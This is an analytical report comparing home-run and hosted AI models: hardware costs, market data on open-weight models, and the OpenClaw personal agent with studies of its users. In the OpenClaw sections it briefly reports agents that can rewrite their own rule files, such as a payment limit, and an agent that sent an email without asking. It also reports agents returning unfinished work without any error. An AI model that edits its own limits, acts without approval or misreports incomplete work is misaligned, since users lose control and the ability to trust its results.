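These tasks were harder as well as longer, so the number of steps doesn't explain the whole drop. The home hardware explains very little of it. On a server with eight data-centre chips, the same models finished about 11 times as fast but scored only about two percentage points higher. The models themselves held the agents back, and they have improved. Qwen4-35B-A3B beat its predecessor on 10 of 12 published tests, including one on command-line work.

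### When the hardware pays for itself

A local model has no monthly bill apart from electricity, so its hardware eventually pays for itself if the hosted bill is large enough. The time this takes is

months to break even = price of hardware ÷ (monthly hosted bill − monthly electricity).

Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at just under $2,500 in August 2025. Suppose that the household already has a computer for the card, that the computer draws 500 watts when the model is working and 60 watts when idle, and that electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

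A light user might run the model for half an hour a day on a computer that would be on anyway, which costs a little over $1 a month. Compared with a $20 subscription, the card would take 134 months, or about 11 years, to pay for itself, and it will probably be obsolete by then.

The case for buying can be much stronger with an always-on agent. Suppose the agent reads 3 million tokens a day and writes 100,000. Most of what it reads is its own instructions and earlier steps, which it sends again with each new request. Willison reports that GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices the agent costs $7 a day, or $210 a month, before any discounts for repeated text. The home computer works for three hours a day and sits idle for the other 21, which costs about $15 a month to run.

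| Use | Hosted bill per month | Electricity per month | Time to recover $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user with a $20 subscription | $20 | $1 | 11 years |
| Always-on agent at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices | $210 | $15 | 13 months |
| Always-on agent at Claude Opus 5.5's prices | $420 | $15 | 6 months |
| Always-on agent on a small hosted model, at an assumed tenth of GPT-6.1 Sol's price | $21 | $15 | 35 years |

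The 13 months and 6 months are misleading because they compare a small model at home with much better ones in a data centre. The last row is the fairer comparison. Anyone satisfied with a small model could also rent one, and an inference provider can run it far more cheaply than a household. A home computer reads the weights from memory to write one token for one person, while a data centre can use the same reading to write tokens for many customers at once. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 queries together on a data-centre chip cut the energy per query by a factor of 12 to 20.

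Falling prices make it even harder to recover the cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the agent's $210 bill falls steadily by a factor of 5 a year, then all the bills it would ever receive add up to

$210 × 12 ÷ ln 5 ≈ $1,570,

where ln is the natural logarithm. That is less than the price of the card, so the hardware never pays for itself, even with free electricity. With Opus 5.5's bill of $420, the break-even time goes from 6 months to about 15 if prices fall by a factor of 5, and the card again never pays for itself if they fall by a factor of 10.

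This calculation assumes that the user always wants the same quality. Many people spend the savings on a better model, so their bills don't fall nearly as fast. The owner of a card also gets better models without paying again, as Qwen users did when the score for a model of that size went from 20 to 25. Someone who already owns a suitable gaming computer pays nothing for hardware, so even a light user saves almost the whole subscription fee from the first month.

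Heavy business use can also make buying hardware worthwhile. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, says that a professional graphics card paid for itself within two or three months at a small software company. Other firms buy hardware for reasons besides cost. McNulty and Copeland (2026), in *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models*, describe a workstation with two high-end graphics cards that their consulting firm uses partly to keep clients' code and data on its own network. Some of those clients prohibit third-party cloud AI entirely, so a cost comparison with hosted models doesn't apply to their work.

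Few households are in that position. For the household whose agent goes through the mail each morning, a $2,500 card used for five years costs about $42 a month. With electricity, that is $23 a month more than a $20 subscription, and an hour of upkeep a month, valued at $24, raises the difference to $47. Neither the average control premium measured in the laboratory nor the privacy promises in Zou's survey would justify even the $23 on its own. For ownership to be worth the money, the household would have to want control much more than the average person does, or already own the machine.

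### Good enough, or the best available

Many household tasks don't get harder as models improve. Once a local model can file a plumber's invoice correctly, a better hosted model can't add much. TerminalBytes describes running Qwen3.8 27B on a Mac Studio for ten days to summarise news feeds and to rename and file scanned documents. It was the first local model the Mac's owner had "trusted enough to leave alone with mundane stuff". Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation for businesses too. If people mostly want agents for tasks like these, the months by which local models trail hosted ones will matter less every year, since a local model has to become good enough only once.

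However, small errors add up when a task has many steps. Suppose that paying a bill takes 20 steps and that any mistake spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time pays 67% of bills correctly (0.98²⁰), while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time pays 90% correctly. The two agents would be hard to tell apart on a single step. With ten bills a month, the weaker agent gets between two and three more wrong on average. If each takes 15 minutes to fix, at $24 an hour, the better agent is worth about $14 a month more, almost as much as the largest average control premium.

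A more capable model has an advantage even on short tasks when mistakes have serious consequences. Mozilla estimates, from data on how long a task models can complete, that open models match closed ones about 4.4 months later, and concludes that either kind will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. But the measure behind this estimate counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, which is too low a success rate for a job like paying bills. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, and by Mozilla's estimate, an open model of the same date would do so on tasks of about 7 hours. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute of work, Opus would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 10 minutes, and the open model only on tasks of up to 6 minutes.

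Both calculations underestimate agents that check their own work. An agent can confirm that a payment went through and try again if it didn't, and a household that approves each payment will catch some of the remaining errors. But local models also fail in ways that retrying doesn't fix. Ellis found that Qwen models could get stuck in endless loops or make things up, especially when heavily quantised to fit a consumer card, and still can't trust them to work unsupervised. An agent stuck in a loop on a home computer runs up no token charges, but it leaves the household's electricity bill unpaid.

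Interconnects argues that many people still pay for the best closed models because these keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it. A household that is happy with its own agent for filing invoices may be less happy when a neighbour's hosted agent can contest a wrong medical bill.

People can also use both. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sent easy queries to small models on a local machine and hard ones to a large model in a data centre. When the system judged difficulty correctly 80% of the time, it cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. The household could set up its agent this way and keep most of its mail, such as the electricity bill, at home. But difficult letters are often private. The clinic's test result would go to the data centre unless the household required medical mail to stay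 on its own machine and accepted a worse reading of it.

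## Market data on open and closed models

Running an open-weight model at home leaves no public record, so the data on open models comes from rented ones. The most detailed source is OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of open and closed models from one account. It publishes each model's price and the number of tokens the model processes. Most of OpenRouter's customers build apps, and its figures exclude subscriptions to hosted assistants such as ChatGPT and models that run on users' own machines.

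### The puzzle in the 2025 data

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) analyses OpenRouter's daily figures from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue, although they cost roughly six times as much per token as open models. Open models still averaged about 90% of closed models' scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. In the first half of 2025, open models took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed score, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

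To estimate what this preference cost, Nagle and Yue looked for cases where an open model "dominated" a closed one, meaning that in the same week it scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA by 75% to 67% and on a coding test by 52% to 46%. It cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue then supposed that everyone using a dominated model switched to an open one that dominated it. For each model,

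saving = tokens used × (closed price − open price).

Over 14 weeks, customers spent about $49 million through OpenRouter and would have saved about $34 million of it, or 70.6%, by switching to open models. They would have saved 57.4% if they had always switched to the best-performing open model, and 80.0% if they had switched to the cheapest one that still beat their old model. Nagle and Yue applied the 70.6% figure to an estimated $35.1 billion market for such services in 2025, which gives $24.8 billion in forgone savings.

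The percentage is more reliable than the dollar figure. The $35.1 billion comes from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Nagle and Yue read as showing $8.6 billion of spending in the first half of the year, and from a projection of rapid growth in the second half. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites the same survey as showing that spending more than doubled during the first half of 2025, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion. That sounds more like a yearly rate than a six-month total. If it was a yearly rate, the market was much smaller than $35.1 billion, and so were the savings.

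### What benchmarks miss

A purchase that looks wasteful on a benchmark can still be sensible. Nagle and Yue tested for dominance on one benchmark at a time and averaged the results over four, so a closed model could lose on science questions and still be better at the work its customers wanted. Programming made up nearly half of OpenRouter's use in late 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. GPQA doesn't test programming, and the coding benchmark uses short competition problems, which differ a good deal from changing a large existing program. Nagle and Yue counted the heavily used Claude Sonnet 4 as dominated at a time when many programmers preferred Anthropic's models.

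Small differences in reliability can also justify a large difference in price. If an agent uses 100,000 tokens to pay a bill, the job costs about 19 cents with a closed model and 2 cents with an open one, at the average summer 2025 prices of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens. A failed payment that takes 15 minutes to fix costs the household $6 if its time is worth $24 an hour. The closed model is therefore worth its higher price if it fails on three fewer payments per hundred. None of the four benchmarks measures how often a model completes a job like this without a mistake.

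The open model that a customer rents may also differ from the one that was tested. Demirer and colleagues found that about 14% of inference providers took more than five times as long to respond as the fastest provider of the same model. Providers can also shorten the context or store the weights less precisely. Nagle and Yue used the lowest price for each model and got similar results with the median price, but neither price measures the quality of service the customer received.

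Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have reasons for choosing closed models that don't show up in their data. A large company can be held responsible when things go wrong, and prompts that a firm has tuned to one model may work badly with another. Nagle and Yue also met organisations that wrongly believed foreign operatives might intercept their queries to a foreign-trained model even if they ran it on their own machines.

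Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that buyers see differences between models with similar scores. At the same score on a combined index of benchmarks, open models cost 87% to 90% less than closed ones, but most tokens still went to closed models. When Anthropic released a new Claude Sonnet, it took customers mainly from older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on other companies' models. If buyers had thought similar models were interchangeable, the new Sonnet should have drawn customers from rivals too. Buyers also wanted more ability for some tasks than for others. Programmers used models close to the best available, while people translating text or playing fictional roles mostly used much weaker ones.

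Some customers of expensive closed models could have captured part of the forgone savings by switching to a cheaper closed model. Nagle and Yue also ran their calculation in reverse, moving everyone who used an open model to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%, partly because few people used open models, but also because many of those models had cheap closed equivalents. Habit is a likely reason customers didn't switch. Demirer and colleagues found that in any given month, more than half of firms used only one model, and most of the others gave over 90% of their use to one.

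### The reversal in 2026

Demirer and colleagues' chart shows the open share of OpenRouter's tokens rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue found no more than about 30% over the summer, so the level depends on how one counts. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to new closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1. Such a quick return to closed models suggests that customers had not chosen open ones for the sake of openness.

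The next surge was much larger. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March 2026 to more than half by the summer. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. DeepSeek also overtook Google that month in the number of requests, a measure that long documents can't inflate. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026) reports that open models had 71.7% of OpenRouter's tokens by November, up from 26.8% a year earlier. That source is a page of AI-written summaries of a company announcement, but its figures fit the other evidence. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion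 tokens in the week to 22 November.

Much of this lead depends on one cheap model. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processing 388 trillion tokens in the thirty days to early December, more than 60% of the total for the top ten. If OpenRouter's overall volume stayed near its November level, that model handled about 43% of the platform's tokens. A leading model's usage can fall quickly. Tencent's Hy4 flash ranked third over those thirty days, but its volume in the latest week was 65% lower than in the week before.

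A second set of figures comes from Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps. Its AI Gateway passes requests from customers' apps to AI companies, much as OpenRouter does. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open models rose from 11% of the gateway's tokens in April to 29% in June, while accounting for just under 4% of spending. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts their July share at 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that their share of tokens reached 56% in August.

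Vercel's June and July shares are too low because they count only the models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serve themselves. They leave out open models from other developers, such as Qwen and GPT-OSS. But the shares make open models look more widespread among customers than they are. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran any open model in production in June, so a minority with heavy workloads probably produced most of the tokens.

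In announcing its report on open-source AI, Mozilla said that open models power "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" and take 4% of the revenue. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report but gives 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue. These last two figures nearly match Nagle and Yue's averages for mid-2025, so the revenue figure may date from before the surge. "Real-world AI usage" is also too broad a description if the one-third figure comes from services like OpenRouter, which have no data on the conversations people have in ChatGPT or with models on their own computers.

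### Why tokens and money diverge

The difference between the two shares follows from the price. If open models process a share s of all tokens and cost a fraction r of the closed price, their share of spending is

s × r ÷ (s × r + 1 − s).

If open models handle 29% of tokens at a tenth of the closed price, their share of spending is 0.029 ÷ (0.029 + 0.71), or 3.9%, which matches Vercel's figure for June. Working backwards from the published shares gives the relative price in July.

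| Data | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Open price as a share of closed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 16% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | About 17% |

Even with August's 56% of tokens, open models would have taken only about 18% of spending at July's relative price.

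Open models are cheap partly because several companies can serve the same model and compete on price. In 2025, sixteen providers on OpenRouter offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open models and 0.9% for closed models, according to Demirer and colleagues.

The two groups of models also do different work. Vercel's customers send large volumes of routine work to cheap models and use expensive ones where mistakes matter more. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens used by coding agents, while Anthropic received more than four fifths of the spending. A firm might have DeepSeek read ten thousand customer messages and Claude write the refund system. DeepSeek would then look dominant by token share but negligible by spending.

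Spending is the better guide to which models people trust with difficult work, and open models' share of it has begun to rise. Nearly all of the increase in July came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Customers who pay that much presumably want more than a low price. But even these models were much cheaper than Anthropic's best, so the increase doesn't show that anyone was paying extra for openness.

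### Renting an open model is not running one

Companies' servers processed nearly all of these tokens, so the figures show demand for cheap models that customers can easily replace, not for self-hosting. OpenRouter sends each request for an open model to one of more than 80 inference providers, based on live performance measurements (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). If the household with the shared mailbox used this service without restricting the choice of provider, the clinic's letter could go to one company and the next letter to another. The household would then have less control over who receives its mail than it would with an ordinary hosted assistant.

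Customers counted in Vercel's open share have even less independence, because the figure includes only open models run on their developers' own servers. A customer who uses DeepSeek this way sends data to DeepSeek, just as a Claude customer sends data to Anthropic. Unlike the Claude customer, though, the DeepSeek customer could run the same model elsewhere.

People who use an app may not know that it runs on an open model. Between June and July, Google's share of the tokens used by personal assistants on Vercel's gateway fell by more than half, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. The companies that built those assistants chose the models, and their users may not have asked for the change. Changing models on the gateway takes one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both months, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models.

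Being able to leave a provider can still be a valuable form of control. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek multiplied its prices for model output by 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. Its customers could look for another provider of the same model, whereas customers of a closed model have to accept a price rise or change models. But that only helps if another provider will run the model. In late 2025, 14 open models on OpenRouter had at least ten providers, and 137 had only one. If the only provider of a model dropped it, a household that was used to that model might have to run it at home.

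Customised models are better evidence that some customers want control of the weights. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that the inference provider Fireworks serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day from models its customers have customised, compared with about 30 trillion a day across all of OpenRouter in late November. These customers are using their freedom to change the weights on a large scale, though on rented machines. Like owners of WordPress sites who pay a hosting company, they control what they run and leave the upkeep to someone else.

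The Fireworks figure also shows how little of the market OpenRouter covers. Nagle and Yue estimated its 2025 share at 0.3% to 1.1%. Its customers are disproportionately young start-ups, and they chose a service designed for comparing models, so they are probably more willing than most buyers to try an open one. Nagle and Yue argue that this makes the neglect of open models in 2025 even more striking, since other buyers presumably neglected them more. For the same reason, open models' majority on OpenRouter in 2026 may not extend to the rest of the market.

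OpenRouter's customers may also have changed. Asplund estimates that its revenue reached $140 million a year in July 2026 after growing 29% a month for four months, so almost two thirds of it was new since March. Revenue per token fell by about 60%. New customers with large, cheap workloads could explain much of the shift to open models, even if no earlier customer switched. The figures will soon be even harder to interpret, because Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, began sending its own users' requests through OpenRouter in November. This will add to the open share even if nobody switches from a closed model.

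### What can be known about local use

Programs such as Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio run models on a user's own computer, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include that use. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article from Mozilla.ai, argues that small models are therefore much more popular than OpenRouter's figures suggest. That is plausible, but the article doesn't count local users, and it promotes a product for tracking them.

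Token counts would make local use look small even if it were common. The always-on household agent from the comparison of hardware costs uses about 22 million tokens a week. A million households running their own such agents would be important for privacy and the oversight of AI, but they would add only about a tenth to OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens.

Other measures come closer to counting local users, but each has its own errors.

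| Measure | What makes it too high | What makes it too low |
|---|---|---|
| Model downloads | Automated repeat downloads, and people who try a model once | One copy used on many machines or for many years |
| Statistics from programs that run local models | Abandoned installations, and business servers | Users who work offline or turn off reporting |
| Hardware sales | Computers bought for games, video editing or office work | Machines people already own or buy second-hand |
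| Surveys | People who mistake a phone app for a local model | Questions that ask only about a person's main assistant |

Downloads are the easiest of these to find, because Hugging Face publishes them. Its spring review of open-source AI (Hugging Face, 2026) relies mainly on activity on its own site. But download counts don't show who downloaded a model or how it was used. A company that tests its software 50 times a day and downloads a model each time produces 1,500 downloads in a month, as many as 1,500 households that each install the model once. An inference provider can download a model once and serve it to a million people. Total downloads could therefore rise or fall for years without any change in the number of people running a model at home.

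Downloads of models compressed to 4 bits or fewer per weight should track home use more closely than total downloads do. Compression makes these models small enough to fit on a gaming card, and data centres have little need for that. Hobbyists who try every new release would still inflate the count.

Usage statistics from the programs that run models could show whether someone uses a model daily or has forgotten it. But people who run a model at home for privacy are among the least likely to share such statistics. Most Home Assistant users apparently don't share theirs, and sharing could be even rarer for software that handles private conversations.

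Hardware sales mostly show how many people could run a model. Someone who buys an RTX 5090 may use it only for games, and Hetzscholdt's six-year-old card would not appear in this year's sales. Sales of computers with far more memory than games or office work require would be a better clue, but businesses buy those too.

Surveys currently give the clearest upper limit on the use of local models, at least as people's main assistants. In Zou's June 2026 survey, local models made up at most about 2% of main assistants, although open-weight token use was already surging.

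## The OpenClaw case: people who run their own agent

Everyone who installs OpenClaw on their own machine runs their own agent, whatever model they connect to it. OpenRouter's figures don't show whether the people who pay for a model also run the agent that uses it. If the wish to own an agent is common anywhere, it should be common among these OpenClaw users, though they may have installed the program for other reasons.

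### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's central component is a gateway, a program that runs in the background on the user's machine and connects a model to chat apps, browser sessions and cloud services. In the household with the shared mailbox, one adult could ask the agent over WhatsApp to pay the plumber. The gateway would combine the message with the agent's standing instructions and memory, send everything to the model, carry out the actions the model chose, and report back in the same chat.

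The memory consists of plain-text Markdown files with simple formatting. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the default ones. USER.md describes the user, IDENTITY.md describes the agent, SOUL.md holds the rules for its behaviour, and TOOLS.md covers the tools it can use. HEARTBEAT.md contains instructions for when and how to connect to different apps. The household can open these files in any text editor, correct them and copy them to another computer. The memory is the part of an agent that a household has most reason to own, according to Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership.

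The agent can edit the files too, so a rule in SOUL.md that limits payments to $200 works only as long as the model follows it and doesn't change it. A firmer limit has to come from the permissions the agent runs under, or from the bank.

Users choose the model their agent runs on. *Agents Unleashed* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the early defaults. Even Llama, which is open-weight, needs 35 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight, more than a top gaming graphics card has. Most people who kept either default would therefore have had to rent access to it.

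OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute its code, which protects users if the project's leaders change their plans. In February 2026, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI and the project began moving to a foundation (OpenClaw Newsletter, 2026). According to Fortune's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026), he had caught the attention of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Both companies launched hosted personal agents later that year. If OpenClaw suffered as a result, its users could keep the version they had and other developers could continue from it.

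The licence doesn't fund this work, though. The Information's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes volunteers trying to keep up with demand while deciding whether OpenClaw should remain an experiment or become something companies can rely on. Version 2.0 came out on 31 August, according to Dotson's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026). InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported that it simplified installation and changed the program's memory and security. The notes for an October release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, list full backups among the main features. People who keep an agent's memory at home have to back it up themselves in case a disk fails, while hosted users can leave that to the provider.

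### How many people use it

OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and went by two other names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, before the end of January. People usually describe its spread in GitHub stars. GitHub is the site where the project publishes its code, and a star is a bookmark that anyone with an account can add without installing the software. Few people remove their stars, so the total can keep rising while use falls.

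OpenClaw Newsletter counted 226,887 stars in late February, about three months after the release. By mid-August there were more than 370,000, so average growth had fallen from roughly 75,000 stars a month to about 26,000. The slowdown fits TMTPost's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里*, a Chinese article published the day after version 2.0 came out, which says the craze for the "lobster" (OpenClaw's nickname in China) had long passed.

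Other measures are closer to actual use, but they vary widely. In February, the newsletter reported 1.2 million downloads a week from npm, a site for sharing code packages, but only 3,284 installations in 30 days through Homebrew, a program that installs software mainly on Macs. The npm rate is more than 1,500 times the Homebrew rate. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper proposing a way to classify agents, cites reports of about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet in late March. According to OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*, the ten models that OpenClaw users used most processed about 8.5 trillion tokens in the month to early December.

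| Measure | Figure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | Over 370,000 in August 2026 | A star doesn't require installing anything |
| npm downloads | 1.2 million a week in February | Every update and automated test can add another |
| Homebrew installations | 3,284 in 30 days in February | Leaves out everyone who installed it another way |
| Copies reachable from the internet | About 500,000 in late March | Includes abandoned copies and leaves out well-protected ones |
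| Tokens processed through OpenRouter | About 8.5 trillion in a month to early December | Leaves out people who get their model elsewhere |

OpenRouter's token figure is the best evidence of active use, because an abandoned agent soon stops using tokens. The figure would correspond to about 90,000 agents as busy as the always-on household agent in the comparison of hardware costs, which uses about 93 million tokens a month. Many people use their agents much less, which would mean more users, and the figure leaves out people who pay a model company directly or run a local model. A few hundred thousand active agents would fit both the token figure and the March count, though the true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

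The project could produce a better estimate. An installation with automatic update checks contacts the project's server about once a day, according to OpenClaw, so the number of daily checks should roughly match the number of running copies. The project's description of this system gives no totals. The checks carry no identifier for a person or machine, and more detailed usage statistics are off unless the owner turns them on. Meta can count the people who have set up its Muse agent because each has an account. OpenClaw's users don't need one, which protects their privacy but makes it hard to tell how many people want it.

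### What OpenClaw users write about

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of these users. It examines what people cared about when they described their own use of OpenClaw on Reddit. The researchers collected 1,100,308 posts and comments from between 31 January and 26 April 2026 that mentioned any of the program's three names. A first screening for personal experience left 187,479.

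GPT-5 mini then coded these posts. For each one, it picked a short passage and identified the main value at stake, the part of the agent involved, and whether the value was met. It chose from a list of 21 values, 12 from earlier research on technology design and nine added for this study. It also recorded any result the writer described, such as saved time or an unexpected bill. The study excluded posts without a clear value, which left 73,093.

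Autonomy was the main value in 19.9% of posts, dependability in 19.8% and affordability in 14.0%. Ma and colleagues sorted the 21 values into six groups. The approximate shares below are calculated from the totals and percentages they report.

| Group | What it covers | Share of posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable operation | Whether the agent keeps working and can recover from faults | 25% | 46.9% |
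| Autonomous operation | Whether the agent helps users pursue their own goals | 24% | 77.3% |
| Affordable operation | Money, tokens and other resources | 23% | 47.9% |
| Reviewability | Whether users can see, approve and answer for what the agent does | 10% | 53.9% |
| Bounded reach | What the agent may access, and who controls that | 10% | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who is able to use the agent at all | 8% | 42.8% |

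The high figure for autonomy is easy to misread. Ma and colleagues define autonomy as people's ability to decide, plan and act in pursuit of their own goals, not as independence from a provider. One user wanted the agent to open programs and search the web, and another planned to give it a phone number and a debit card. A hosted agent that did the same things would provide this kind of autonomy just as well.

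Privacy, data sovereignty (authority over how one's data is stored and used) and property ownership are closer to a wish to own an agent. They belong to the bounded reach group, which also includes security, identity and keeping information in its proper context. This group led in only about 7,200 posts, or 9.8%, so the three values closest to ownership must have led in fewer. Some wish for control may also appear under reviewability, which includes meaningful human control over what the agent does.

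These shares probably understate how much users care about ownership. The study assigned each post only one main value, so a complaint about a bill counted as affordability even if the writer had installed OpenClaw for privacy. People also tend to write about what is going wrong or what they have just achieved, so someone whose files have simply stayed on their own machine has little reason to post about it. The study is therefore better evidence of what people focus on once they run an agent than of why they started.

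People who ran their own agents often spent their time on upkeep. One user had stopped updating because each new version broke something that took several hours to fix. Another wrote that an agent "never actually transitions from 'planning' to 'doing'", no matter how often they approved its plan. Free models could also return unfinished work without an error message, so users went back to checking the results themselves.

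Costs were unpredictable too. One user found they had been paying for 48 "heartbeats" a day, in which the agent started up to check for scheduled tasks. Another reported that the agent used 2.88 million tokens in half an hour on small jobs such as playing a song. Ma and colleagues divided an agent into 18 parts and found that the one that tracks and bills resources had the worst record, with the value at stake met in only 35.3% of posts about it.

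Some users found it easier to control what their agent could reach by running it outside their home. One ran OpenClaw on Lightsail, Amazon's service for renting small servers, to keep it away from their own files. Another switched from self-hosting to managed hosting and wrote that "my weekends came back". Both still used an open-source harness, but on someone else's hardware. This might make sense for a household that worries more about its agent's mistakes than about a hosting company looking at its data.

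Users were also least satisfied with bounded reach, relative to what would be expected. Some parts of an agent attract more complaints than others, so Ma and colleagues calculated how often each group's values would have been met if its posts had followed the average for the parts they discussed. Bounded reach values were met 10.8 percentage points less often than this, while autonomous operation values were met 17.0 points more often. In posts about risk, people mostly described access they had given the agent themselves rather than harm they had suffered. Running an agent at home had replaced some of their worries about a provider with worries about their own settings.

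The percentages are best read as rough estimates. Ma and colleagues couldn't tell how many posts came from the same person. In a sample of 400 posts, human coders agreed with the value GPT-5 mini assigned 94% of the time, but they had seen its answers first, and agreement was much weaker for rare values. Some posts may also be advertising. Two of the 24 quotations illustrating the study's themes praise the same product, written both times as "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)", and one describes it as a way out after three failed installations.

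### Why users intend to stay

*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 436 OpenClaw users, of whom 42% were students and 59% had a postgraduate degree. On a five-point scale, their intention to keep using OpenClaw averaged 3.90 and their concern about privacy averaged 3.21.

Du used structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly answers are related along a chain the researcher specifies in advance. In Du's chain, benefits improve people's attitude to OpenClaw, worries increase their distrust, and attitude and distrust affect their intention to keep using it. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives that path's total strength.

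| Path to intention | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw is better than the alternatives | 0.32 × 0.49 | 0.16 |
| OpenClaw seems intelligent | 0.27 × 0.49 | 0.13 |
| OpenClaw adapts to the user | 0.21 × 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Using OpenClaw is risky | 0.28 × −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Concern about privacy | 0.24 × −0.22 | −0.05 |
| OpenClaw's decisions are hard to understand | 0.19 × −0.22 | −0.04 |

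In the survey, people's intention to keep using OpenClaw was about three times as strongly related to how useful they found it as to their concern about privacy. The survey couldn't establish cause, since people who have already decided to keep a program may describe it more generously. It also included only people who had used OpenClaw, so it can't show what puts others off, and it had no questions about ownership or control.

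The privacy questions are also hard to interpret. Respondents rated their concern about the personal information "OpenClaw collects", but OpenClaw is a program people run themselves, not a company where they have accounts. When someone runs it at home with a rented model, the model company receives most of the sensitive text. Respondents could have been worried about that company, the program's access to their files, or OpenClaw's developers. Each worry calls for a different remedy, and a local model would address only the first.

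### Wanting approval and giving it

A smaller study from July 2026, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen), tested what kind of control people want while an agent is working. It gave 20 computer science students five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, which none of them had used before. The students worked on the researchers' machine with invented documents, so they had nothing of their own at stake.

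For four of the tasks, such as finding a payment deadline or comparing internship offers, the students only moderately wanted the agent to ask before acting, with average ratings between 2.40 and 2.85 out of 5. For the fifth, writing and sending an email to a professor, the average was 4.65. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without asking. One had explicitly told it to send the email, yet still thought it should have offered a chance to review the message first.

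Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", because students could accept that the agent had done a good job and still object that it had acted. They suggest that people object most when an action can't be undone and other people can see it. The agent also did worst on the email, with an average success rating of 3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks. Students may have wanted to check the email partly because they doubted its quality.

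None of this requires owning an agent. A hosted agent can show a draft and wait for approval, and OpenAI and Meta have good reason to offer that. These students wanted a little control at the right moment. Similarly, people in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiment relied on a model more when they could adjust its answers slightly.

People who can approve or refuse each of their agent's actions may not use that power much. According to Mozilla's report on open-source AI, users approve up to 93% of agents' requests. That figure covers agents in general rather than self-run ones specifically, and it doesn't show whether users approved requests carelessly. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which five are mistakes. A careful user who refuses all five mistakes and two harmless requests approves 93%. A careless user who refuses seven requests at random also approves 93%, but on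 average lets through more than four of the five mistakes. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how often people approve requests they should refuse.

The posts that Ma and colleagues studied suggest why people might stop reading permission requests. One user couldn't stop a Mac mini from asking permission for things they had already told the agent to do. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open to authorise each step by hand. Users were much happier with limits they set once. One let the agent contact people on their behalf under the single rule that "nothing sends without a human".

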